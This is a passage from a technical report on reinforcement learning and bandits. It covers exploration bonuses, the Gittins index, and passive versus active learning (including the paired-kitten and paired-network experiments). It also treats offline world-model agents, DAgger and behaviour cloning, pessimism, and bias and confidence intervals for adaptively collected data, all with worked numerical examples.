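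Some 2026 work still uses ordinary interaction but directs exploration more carefully. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the learner sub-goals based on its progress so far, partly because novelty bonuses can bias it towards inferior policies. The paper reports more efficient exploration in tasks with discrete situations and rare rewards. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) gives bonuses at the edge of the region the learner has already explored. In simulated robot tasks, its method outperformed an earlier boundary method that used the same measure of novelty, which suggests that both the measure of novelty and the placement of the bonus matter.

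There is no general principle for choosing between these methods. A 2024 doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Active Learning in Dynamic Environments*, shows that when actions affect later observations, existing principles of exploration can be arbitrarily far from the best possible learning rate on some problems.

### Why the exact solution is rarely available

In principle there is an exact answer, which is to treat the learner's beliefs as part of its situation and plan ahead. If $b$ is the current belief and $m$ the number of rounds left, the best achievable total is

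$$V_m(b) = \max_a \left\{ \mathbb{E}[r \mid b, a] + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{m-1}(b') \mid b, a\right] \right\}$$

where $b'$ is the belief after seeing the result. Information needs no separate bonus in this equation, since its value appears in the second term as better decisions later.

Suppose one option is known to pay off 55% of the time and the other has an unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. The unknown option's expected rate is 50%, so a greedy learner with two rounds left takes the known one twice and expects 1.10 payoffs. If it tries the unknown option first, a success raises that option's expected rate to 2/3, and a failure sends the learner back to the known option. The expected total is

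$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108$$

so one experiment is just worthwhile. With three rounds left, exploring first is worth 1.725 against 1.65.

The calculation soon becomes too large because it has to cover every belief the learner might reach. With two options of unknown quality, 100 rounds can end in 176,851 different records of successes and failures, and with ten options, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Tasks with many steps are even harder to compute, since each belief also has to describe how actions change the situation. The same obstacle made Feldbaum's optimal dual controllers intractable.

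One important exception is when the options are independent, only the chosen option's state changes, and the learner discounts future rewards at a constant rate. The *Gittins index* then gives an exact solution, and it can be calculated for each option separately. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the learner indifferent between taking that payment forever and continuing to try the option, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The best policy always picks the option with the highest index. Russo and colleagues note that even this takes much more computation than Thompson sampling, and that the result fails for more complicated problems, such as those where one option's results give information about another.

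Other approximations simplify a different part of the equation. The knowledge gradient plans as if the learner could learn only from the next trial. Thompson sampling avoids the sum over future beliefs by drawing one possible world and planning as if it were true, while optimism replaces the value of information with a bonus. To test an approximation, one can solve a small version of the problem exactly, for example with two options and 20 rounds, and measure how much worse the approximation does.

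### How exploration fails

RND's flat curve on Deepsea is typical of exploration that stops too early. The learner meets fewer and fewer new situations while its reward stays low. One cause is a bonus that fades before the learner has followed up on it. Wahab and colleagues showed this by training VBE's predictors one step at a time, without the link to later steps. The errors apparently shrank too fast, and the learner covered less of the grid. Another cause is a small ensemble, whose members can all converge on a mediocre option. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, with 100 options scored by a neural network, an ensemble of 30 networks was enough for good results. Logging the number of distinct situations visited and the number of trials per action usually reveals the problem sooner than tracking reward does.

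A novelty bonus can also keep drawing the learner back to noise. Suppose a maze contains a screen that shows a new random picture at every step. The pictures never become familiar, so if each one gives a bonus of 0.02, watching for 100 steps adds up to 2, more than the reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND can keep giving high novelty scores to random observations. A bonus that stays high in one place however often the learner returns is a sign of this problem. Lowering the bonus everywhere would also weaken useful exploration, so researchers look for measures that separate ignorance that more data would reduce from randomness that would remain.

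Delayed outcomes affect the rules differently. In the three-option example above, suppose the next 1,000 choices have to be made before any results arrive. Thompson sampling would choose the first option about 820 times and the third about 180 times. UCB1 would choose the third option all 1,000 times, because its index of 2.1 would stay the highest until new data came in. If UCB1 instead counted trials when they started, rather than when their results arrived, the third option's bonus would shrink with each trial, and UCB1 would switch to another option after about 140 trials in a row.

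Delays can also distort the averages. A lender's newest type of loan may seem the safest only because its borrowers haven't had time to default. The lender can check for this by comparing all loans at the same age, such as six months after approval.

If the options change over time, a rule that explores less and less will eventually rely on outdated results. The simplest remedy is to ignore data older than some fixed window. Russo and colleagues also describe a version of Thompson sampling that forgets gradually. Before adding any new result, it updates every option in every round by

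$$\alpha \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\alpha + \gamma\bar\alpha, \qquad \beta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\beta + \gamma\bar\beta$$

where $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ describe what the learner would believe with no data. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the evidence about an untried option loses half its weight in 69 rounds, so the learner eventually tries it again. Even an option chosen every time never has the weight of more than about 100 results. The price is permanent exploration, and regret per round no longer falls to zero.

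Faster change doesn't always call for more exploration. If the best option changes before the learner can find it and benefit from it, most of the trials are wasted, and it may be better to settle for a good option. The same applies when time is short. A gambler with 20 plays and 50 slot machines can't try them all, and should probably stick with the best of the first few.

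## Learning a policy from data that another policy collected

The exploration rules in the previous section assume that the learner can act, but often the data has already been collected by someone else. For example, a hospital has years of treatment records, and a robotics company has recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. Learning offline from such records involves no new mistakes, because the learner doesn't act while it trains. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the branch of offline learning that aims to find a policy that earns more reward than the recorded one. The practical question is whether the records are enough or the learner also needs some experience of its own.

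### Paired kittens and paired networks

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, but the kittens that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

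A follow-up in 1970 supported them. Each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other while it rode, and it later passed the cliff test only with the eye it had used while walking. But other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues showed kittens that couldn't walk something interesting, toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens did learn to see depth. The original passengers may therefore have failed partly because they were paying less attention.

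A neural network processes every example it gets, so inattention can't explain the same result in one. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a neural-network version of the carousel experiment. Two networks of identical design, with different random starting weights, learned to play 57 Atari games. Only the active network's moves produced training data, and both networks trained on the same batches of it in the same order. The passive network played only in tests, and the researchers kept those games out of its training data.

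The passive network generally failed to learn from the same data that the active network learned from successfully. Both networks estimated the *value* of each move, the total future reward expected after it, and picked the move with the highest value. After 100 million steps, they rated different moves highest in more than 75% of states, on average across the 57 games. Their estimates tended to agree for the move that the active network rated highest, and agreed less for the others.

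A passive network can estimate the value of the usual move correctly and still play differently from the active network. Suppose a state has ten possible moves, the best of which is worth 1 point more than each of the others. The passive network's estimate for the best move is exact, because the active network makes that move all the time, but its estimates for the other nine have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. In 79% of such states, at least one of the nine will have a higher estimate than the best move. Halving the errors would reduce this to 19%.

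Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a "forked" test, which removed the difference in starting weights. They trained one network to play well, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing to supply data, while only the copy kept learning. The copy started out playing as well as the original but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. It got worse more slowly when it trained instead on a fixed store of the last million steps before the fork, which came from many successive versions of the original.

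When 10–20% of each training batch came from the passive network's own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and at 50% it closed. The network played throughout training and stored the data, and the researchers varied only the share of each batch drawn from it, so these percentages don't measure how much interaction the network needed.

### Coverage, generalisation and the learner's own estimates

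Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. The record might have poor coverage of the moves that the active network rarely makes. The network might generalise wrongly from the moves it sees to those it doesn't. Or it might be learning from its own mistaken estimates, a practice called *bootstrapping*. In bootstrapping, the training target for a move is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

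where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $Q(s',a')$ is the network's own estimate for each move $a'$ in the next state $s'$. (The networks used a refinement of this formula that reduces overestimation.) If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the best-looking next move is overvalued by 10 points, the target is 9.9 points too high even if the current move is common in the data.

They tested each cause by changing one thing at a time:

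| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Gave the passive network the active network's targets | It stopped overestimating, but the gap shrank only a little |
| Bootstrapping | Trained a forked copy on the scores that followed each move, with no bootstrapping | Its predictions were accurate on the recorded play, but its own play still collapsed |
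| Coverage | Made the active network choose more random moves | The passive network did better relative to the active one |
| Coverage | Made the game sometimes ignore a move and repeat the last one | No substantial change |
| Generalisation | Let the two networks share every layer except the last | The passive network matched the active one |

Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The results of the two coverage tests are consistent, because a more random player tries moves it would otherwise avoid, whereas a game that repeats the last move adds randomness without adding new choices to the data. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it hadn't trained long enough.

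The evidence on generalisation is less direct. Sharing layers with the active network limits how differently the passive network can generalise, but it also gives the passive network much of what the active one has learned. In a few small control tasks, the gap between active and passive performance was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones, and the researchers could only guess why. Still, generalisation very likely plays some role, because a network produces a value for every move, including those it has almost no data on. A lookup table with enough data on every move would not need to extrapolate.

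The experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, without the safeguards that offline methods add. They show that data good enough for one learner can be inadequate for another. They don't show how much a better offline algorithm could learn from the same data.

### Drifting into unfamiliar states

Learning how the world works might seem safer than learning the values of actions, since an action has the same effect whichever policy chose it. With a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what each action leads to, the learner can practise inside the model and needs the real world only for data.

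*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with DreamerV3, a widely used system of this kind, on 31 tasks in simulated walking, manipulation and simple games. An active agent collected its own data over a million steps. One offline agent received the active agent's whole record at the start, and another received the active agent's batches in the same order. Both generally did worse than the active agent. The one with the whole record sometimes learned faster at first, because its data included successful runs from the beginning.

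In one task, the agent moves a ball through a maze to a goal. Only the active agent solved it. A typical place on its route appeared 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for places on the two offline agents' routes. Chen and colleagues explain the failures as a cycle:

1. The world model has errors in places with little data, and some of these errors make a bad action look good.
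2. The policy practises inside the model, so it learns to take such actions.
3. An active agent would now try the action, see the bad result and correct the model. An offline agent gets no such correction.
4. In use, the action takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where the model is less accurate still, and the next action is worse.

At one point in the maze, the model's reconstructed picture showed the ball near the goal when it was far away. But errors in the world model were only part of the problem, because an offline agent that used an exact copy of the active agent's model at every stage of training still did worse than the active agent, slightly in some tasks and much worse in others.

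Chen and colleagues treated the second half of the active agent's record, collected when the agent was already skilled, as expert data. Agents trained only on that half did worse than agents trained on an equally large sample from the whole record, which also included what happens after mistakes. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped in many tasks, but in the hardest ones most of it was irrelevant. In those tasks, it worked better to reward the data-collecting agent partly for the task and partly for reaching places where several models disagreed. The best share of the reward for exploration was 50% in one task and 90% in two others, so it has to be tuned.

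The offline agents also recovered when they could collect a little data themselves. On a fixed schedule, new data equal to 10% of the record brought them level with the active agent in the tasks that Chen and colleagues highlight. An adaptive schedule needed less. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran the current policy for four episodes and calculated

$$\text{novelty ratio} = \frac{\text{world model's error on the policy's own runs}}{\text{world model's error on the recorded runs}}$$

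If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 more steps with its current policy. The new data averaged 5.67% of the record, with a median of 3.6% and a maximum of 20%. It came to no more than 10% in 26 of the 31 tasks.

The 6% figure excludes the checks. Training for a million steps involves 200 checks of four episodes each. In the two tasks with 500-step episodes, that adds up to 400,000 steps of interaction, compared with about 57,000 steps of new training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on these checks and suggest that they could be less frequent. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot the checks would take far more time than collecting the new data.

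### Errors that compound in imitation

In *behaviour cloning*, a learner copies what an expert did instead of estimating values. In the worst case, described in the section on how actions shape data, a program that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encountered makes up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts on its own for $T$ steps.

An example that Ross and colleagues cite shows how this happens. Suppose a program has to continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, by looking at the last digit and writing the other one. It slips with probability $\epsilon$ each time. During training it always sees the correct last digit, so each slip costs one mistake. In use it sees its own last digit, so after a slip every digit is wrong until a second slip puts it back in step. Digit $t$ is therefore wrong if the number of slips so far is odd. Adding up the chance of that for each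 digit gives the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the training error suggests 0.1 mistakes in 100 digits and 1 in 1,000. The formula gives 4.7 and 284.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects corrections along the learner's own path:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
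2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If the final policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the largest extra cost a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot trained by plain copying makes 100 moves per trip and errs 0.1% of the time in the expert's situations. Its worst case is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ mistakes per trip. Suppose that after corrections it errs 0.2% of the time in its own, harder situations, and that an expert could recover from any wrong move within 5 steps. Its extra cost is then at most $5 \times 100 \times 0.002 = 1$. But if a wrong move can leave the robot stuck in a stairwell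 for the rest of the trip, $u$ is close to 100 and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a racing game by copying a human driver, with about 1,000 examples per lap. Adding more of the human's laps didn't improve the program, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of how to get free. DAgger is still a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

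Corrections take an expert's time and aren't always worth it. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared policies that copied different kinds of automated expert. DAgger gave meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information. With one of the less informed experts, it more than doubled training time and improved the policy only marginally.

Theory also suggests that plain copying is better than its reputation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed copying with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in one run out of ten. Each demonstration then has a 10% chance of revealing the difference, so the chance that the policy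 matches all 100 demonstrations is about 0.003%, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 1,000. A policy that does match them all will rarely make a first mistake, so errors will seldom compound.

In general, leaving out constants, the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{R \ln |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward at stake in a run, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, it is about 1.4% of $R$, however long the run. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert can't improve on this.

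The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and the same policy applies at every step. The racing program computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours, so it probably couldn't match a human driver, which may be why corrections helped it so much. Foster and colleagues still expect that interaction often helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

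Continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint, are another exception. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic copy of an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable when left alone. A 1-millimetre error that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

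Their proof uses two machines that need different corrections, and demonstrations that don't reveal which machine the learner has. A policy that imitates the expert's corrections closely enough will destabilise one of the machines. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. It describes a worst case. Foster and colleagues' simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, did no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues find that some common techniques help, such as committing to several actions at a time, and that ordinary copying works if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

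### Pessimism about actions with few records

If a learner has to rely on a fixed record, it can at least distrust the parts with little data. This is *pessimism*, and it reverses the upper confidence bounds of the previous section. A simple version gives each action the score

$$\bar{x}_i - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ and $n_i$ are again the action's average reward and number of trials, and $c$ is the strength of the caution. An offline learner never finds out that it has overrated an action, so it needs this protection more than a learner that can act.

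Suppose a record contains one action that succeeded in 240 of 400 trials, or 60%, and 20 others with 4 trials each and a true success rate of 50%. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of these 20 succeeded 3 or 4 times. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost certainly pick a worse action and estimate its success rate at 75% or more. With $c = 1$, the pessimistic learner always picks the well-tried action, which scores $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$, because even a perfect record of 4 out of 4 scores only $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

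The pessimistic learner would make the same choice even if one of the 20 actions had a true success rate of 90%. No result in four trials could have changed its choice, so it would go on losing an average of 0.3 successes a round. Five more trials of each action, 100 in all, would mostly fix this. An action would then need at least 8 successes in 9 trials to beat 0.55, which a 90% action achieves 77% of the time and a 50% action 2% of the time. A modest amount of interaction can therefore help a pessimistic learner much more than one that already trusts its record.

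Chen and colleagues review several ways to apply the same idea to tasks with many steps. Some methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the world model is uncertain. Others keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. Staying close protects the learner only to the extent that the original policy was good, and it limits how much the learner can improve.

### When passive training is enough

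Some offline learners do very well. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without letting it play during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to accomplish it from offline data alone.

Dreamer 4 first learns a world model from video, most of which needn't include the player's actions. It then learns to copy the recorded players, and finally improves by practising inside the model, with a penalty for straying too far from the copied behaviour. It substantially outperformed an earlier offline agent that used 100 times as much data, so the amount of data can't fully explain how well these agents perform. The accuracy of the model probably matters a lot, and the penalty guards against the kind of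 drift that Chen and colleagues saw.

Variety in the recorded data also helps. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on the complete histories of other agents learning 60 Atari games, at 200 million frames per run. These histories run from beginner to expert, so they include many mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues call the paper's offline results strong, and suspect that their own results differed because their passive network drew on only the latest million steps. When they let the network draw on more steps, it did somewhat better, but this seemed mostly to delay its decline. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it at full scale.

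Human demonstrations can also be more useful than a learner's own trial and error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that learning from demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. It recommends checking the data's coverage and the change in conditions between training and use before attributing a failure to imitation.

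Passive training can teach a learner to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, built systems of five variables, A to E, each with different causal links. An expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating records of the expert. In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the learner had to discover this through its own experiments. It still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

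In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner experimented on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model trained only on text, giving it four worked examples of a similar task. The model could apply the strategy to a new kind of cause only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

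The learner took a procedure from the record, but it still had to act to get facts about each new system. In this report's terms, passive training produced an active learner. The method needs a record in which somebody experiments, and the learner must be able to experiment when it is used. The tests also favoured the method, with small systems, few possible experiments and unlimited demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning in general.

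### How much interaction to buy

These results suggest starting with none and buying interaction in small amounts, according to where the learner goes when it acts for itself. (Language models raise the same choice between recorded and fresh data, which a later section covers.)

1. **Look for mistakes and alternatives in the record.** If it contains only clean expert runs, or only one action in each kind of situation, the learner will probably need data of its own. If it shows many policies, errors and recoveries, it may need none.
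2. **Train cautiously, then run the policy briefly.** Compare the model's prediction errors on these runs with its errors on recorded runs. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 1.35 is a reasonable first guess, but it comes from simulated tasks. Where a bad run could hurt someone, the safeguards in a later section come first. (The next section covers estimating the value of an untried policy without running it.)
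3. **If the runs are unfamiliar, collect data with the current policy.** A budget of 10% of the record would have been enough in 26 of Chen and colleagues' 31 tasks. It is better to spread it over training than to add a little very rarely. Additions amounting to just 1% made training unstable in some tasks, and sometimes left the agent worse off than no new data at all.
4. **If the runs are familiar but the results are poor, buy something else.** More data from the same policy will mostly repeat what the record already shows. The learner needs to explore, or to get corrections from an expert who knows something it doesn't. Corrections are most useful when mistakes are recoverable.
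5. **Stop when the next batch would cost more than it saves.**

Suppose a warehouse has a million recorded steps from its robot arms and can collect more in batches of 20,000 for \$3,000 each. A failed pick costs \$0.50, and the new policy will make 100,000 picks before the warehouse replaces it. The first batch raises the success rate from 62% to 74%, which prevents 12,000 failures and saves \$6,000. The second raises it to 79% and saves \$2,500, less than its \$3,000 cost. If later batches are likely to help less, the warehouse should stop after these two, which together equal 4% of its original data. If the policy were going to make a million picks, the second batch would save \$25,000, and a third would probably be worth buying.

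The warehouse also has to run test picks to measure these gains. It needs about 1,000 per policy to tell 74% from 79% with reasonable confidence. These picks are the learner's own experience, so the warehouse can add them to the training data after scoring them.

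## Estimating and testing from data the learner collected

The warehouse in the previous section can trust the success rates from its test picks because it fixed the number of picks in advance. A learner that gives more trials to whichever option is doing well can't trust its averages in the same way, even if it records every result correctly.

Suppose a learner estimates a fair coin's success rate by tossing it once, then tossing it again only if the first toss succeeds. Half the time the first toss fails and the final average is 0. Otherwise the average is 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, or 0.75 in expectation. The expected average is therefore 0.375, below the coin's true success rate of 0.5.

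A learner that favors options with high averages tends to underestimate its options. It keeps trying an option that starts out lucky, so later results can bring that average back down, but it may drop an option that starts out unlucky and leave the low average uncorrected. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that every option's expected average is at or below its true mean if the rule for collecting data meets two conditions. First, all else equal, raising an option's average never makes the rule less likely to pick it. Second, when the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected average is strictly below the true mean if the option's results influence how often the rule tries it. Greedy policies, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and at least one upper-confidence-bound rule meet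 both conditions.

The best option isn't always the least affected. Suppose a learner tries two options once each and gives a third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. Nie and colleagues calculate the biases as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$$

If option 1 pays off 60% of the time and option 2 pays off 50%, the expected averages in the learner's data are 54% and 45%. In longer simulations of 500 rounds, the bias in the best option's average soon vanished under the upper-confidence-bound rule. Under a greedy policy, the bias levelled off because in some runs the learner permanently stopped choosing the best option after unlucky results.

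Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) distinguish four sources of bias in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*. Unequal sampling is one, and the other three can push estimates upwards. The second is the decision when to stop. If someone tosses a fair coin at most twice and stops at the first success, the expected average is 0.625. The third is the choice of which option to report. If two people toss a fair coin once each and report only the better result, they report 0.75 on average. The fourth is choosing in hindsight which moment's average to quote, such as an option's average on the day it peaked. A team that announces the winning option's success rate may therefore overstate it, even though each option's average is too low in expectation.

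More data usually helps, but a large expected number of trials doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose a learner drops an option permanently if its first result is among the most extreme 5%, and otherwise keeps trying it forever. The expected number of trials grows without limit, yet in 5% of runs the estimate stays at that one extreme result. Shin and colleagues show that the sample average converges to the true mean if the actual number of trials, not just its expectation, grows without limit.

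### Weighting by propensity

Now suppose the second toss happens with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The plain average has an expected value of 0.40. To remove the bias, divide the second result by the probability that the second toss would happen, count a missing toss as zero, and divide the total by 2 in every run:

| First toss | Second toss | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
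|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 22.5% | 1 | 1.06 |
| Success | Failure | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success | None | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Success | 2.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure | Failure | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | None | 45% | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimates average exactly 0.5. But one run in 40 gives an estimate of 5 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The root-mean-square error is 0.83, compared with 0.43 for the biased plain average.

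This method is *inverse propensity weighting*. For an option $w$ over $T$ rounds, the estimate is

$$\hat Q(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\,Y_t$$

where $A_t$ is the option chosen, $Y_t$ its result and $e_t(w)$ the logged propensity. The formula divides by $T$, which is fixed, and not by the number of times the learner chose the option, which depends on luck.

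A *doubly robust* estimator reduces the variance by starting from a prediction $\hat m_t(w)$ and weighting only the surprise. Each round contributes

$$\hat\Gamma_t(w) = \hat m_t(w) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\left(Y_t - \hat m_t(w)\right)$$

Predicting 0.5 for the second toss lowers the most extreme estimate from 5 to 2.75 and the typical error from 0.83 to 0.64. The method is called doubly robust because, in studies where analysts have to estimate the propensities, it works in large samples if either the propensities or the predictions are right. When the log contains the true propensities, even a bad prediction causes no bias, provided it uses only earlier data.

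An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a trial of two equally good options. The trial splits the first half of its rounds evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to the option that looks better. An option's second-half results have a propensity of 0.9 if it starts well and 0.1 if it starts badly, and the lower propensity makes the weighted estimate much noisier. With 10,000 rounds and results that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.012 after a good start and 0.024 after a bad one. Because the start depends on luck, the estimates across many runs don't follow a normal distribution.

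Hadad and colleagues correct this with a second set of weights, $h_t$, that give less influence to rounds with low propensities:

$$\hat Q_h(w) = \frac{\sum_t h_t(w)\,\hat\Gamma_t(w)}{\sum_t h_t(w)}$$

The simplest choice is $h_t = \sqrt{e_t}$. In the example, rounds in the first half get a weight of 0.71, and rounds in the second half get 0.95 or 0.32. A round's contribution to the variance of the numerator is proportional to $h_t^2/e_t$, which is 1 for every round in every run. The numerator therefore has the same variance whether the option started well or badly, and the error divided by its standard error is approximately normal. The standard error in the unlucky case also falls, from 0.024 to about 0.020. The method adds a small bias that disappears in long experiments. It works only if the propensities don't shrink too fast, which rules out the most aggressive bandit algorithms.

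In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds, intervals based on these weights contained the true value about as often as they should, even for a poor option tried only about 50 times. The plain average often had a smaller error, especially when the options clearly differed, but the ordinary interval around it contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. An analyst may therefore want to use the plain average as the estimate and a different method for the interval.

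### The value of a policy that never ran

The same weights can estimate how a new policy would have done, using only the old policy's log. This is *off-policy evaluation*. If $X_t$ is the situation and $\pi$ the new policy, the estimate of its average reward is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid X_t)}{e_t(A_t \mid X_t)}\,Y_t$$

Suppose a shop showed page design A to 90% of its visitors and design B to 10%, at random, and logged these results:

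| Visitors | Design | Visits | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | 4,500 | 450 |
| New | B | 500 | 25 |
| Returning | A | 4,500 | 540 |
| Returning | B | 500 | 100 |

Overall, 11.15% of visits led to a purchase. The shop is considering a policy that shows A to new visitors and B to returning ones, so only the top and bottom rows count. The estimate is

$$\frac{450/0.9 + 100/0.1}{10{,}000} = 15\%$$

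with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The new policy is very probably better, although the shop has never used it. But most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 returning visitors who saw B, so the log of 10,000 visits is only as informative as about 1,200 visits under the new policy would be. A doubly robust version with perfect predictions would reduce the standard error only to 0.92 points, because individual purchases are hard to predict.

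If a bandit algorithm had collected the log, changing the propensities in response to results, the formula would still give an unbiased estimate, but a confidence interval would also need adaptive weights. If the old policy had never shown B to returning visitors, the log would contain no such cases to weight.

Policies that take many steps are much harder to evaluate because the weights from each step multiply. If the old policy had a 50% chance of agreeing with the new one at each of 20 decisions, only about one recorded run in a million would match the new policy at every step, and that run would get a weight of about a million. For long tasks, analysts therefore rely more on a learned model or value estimate, which can have the extrapolation errors described in the previous section.

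Comparing many candidates causes a different problem, because the highest score tends to overstate the value of the policy that earned it. If the shop scores 100 policies that are all truly worth 15%, with independent errors of 1 point, the best score will average about 17.5%. The shop can avoid this bias by choosing the policy on one random half of its visits and estimating its value on the other half.

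### Why ties break ordinary confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In large samples, it contains the true mean in about 95% of repeated experiments if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Suppose instead that a learner tries an option 100 times, then drops it if its average is more than one standard error below the true mean, and otherwise tries it many thousands more times. A greedy learner would do this if it knew that an alternative's mean reward was exactly at that cutoff. The learner drops the option in 16% of runs, and the interval misses the true mean in about 16% of those. It misses in about 5% of the remaining runs, which makes the overall miss rate 6.7%. A learner that reconsiders after every trial has many more chances to stop when the average is misleading.

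The ordinary interval does work in long experiments if the option's number of trials is *stable*. This means that there is a fixed sequence $n_T$, which doesn't depend on luck, such that

$$\frac{N_T}{n_T} \to 1$$

where $N_T$ is the actual number of trials after $T$ rounds. In a sufficiently long experiment, one could then predict the number of trials almost exactly before starting.

Whether this holds depends on the algorithm and on how close the options are. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that under Thompson sampling, the number of trials is stable for every inferior option, and for the best option if there is only one. If two or more options tie for best, their shares stay random however long the experiment runs. With two tied options, one run might end with a split near 80 to 20 and the next near 40 to 60, because no difference in reward favours a particular split. The normalised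 errors of the tied options then don't follow a normal distribution. Han shows how to simulate their actual distribution and build intervals from it. That distribution depends on how many options are tied, which an analyst rarely knows.

In *Inference for Batched Bandits*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove that a similar failure occurs with algorithms that update after each batch of users, including ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and a batched version of UCB. Exact ties between options are rare in practice, but a small enough difference causes much the same problem at any given sample size. To fix this, they compare the options separately within each batch, where the propensities are constant, and then combine the results. If three batches give differences of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 standard errors, the combined statistic is $(1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5)/\sqrt{3} = 2.02$, just past the usual threshold of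 1.96. This works even if all the rewards rise or fall between batches, as long as the difference between the options stays the same.

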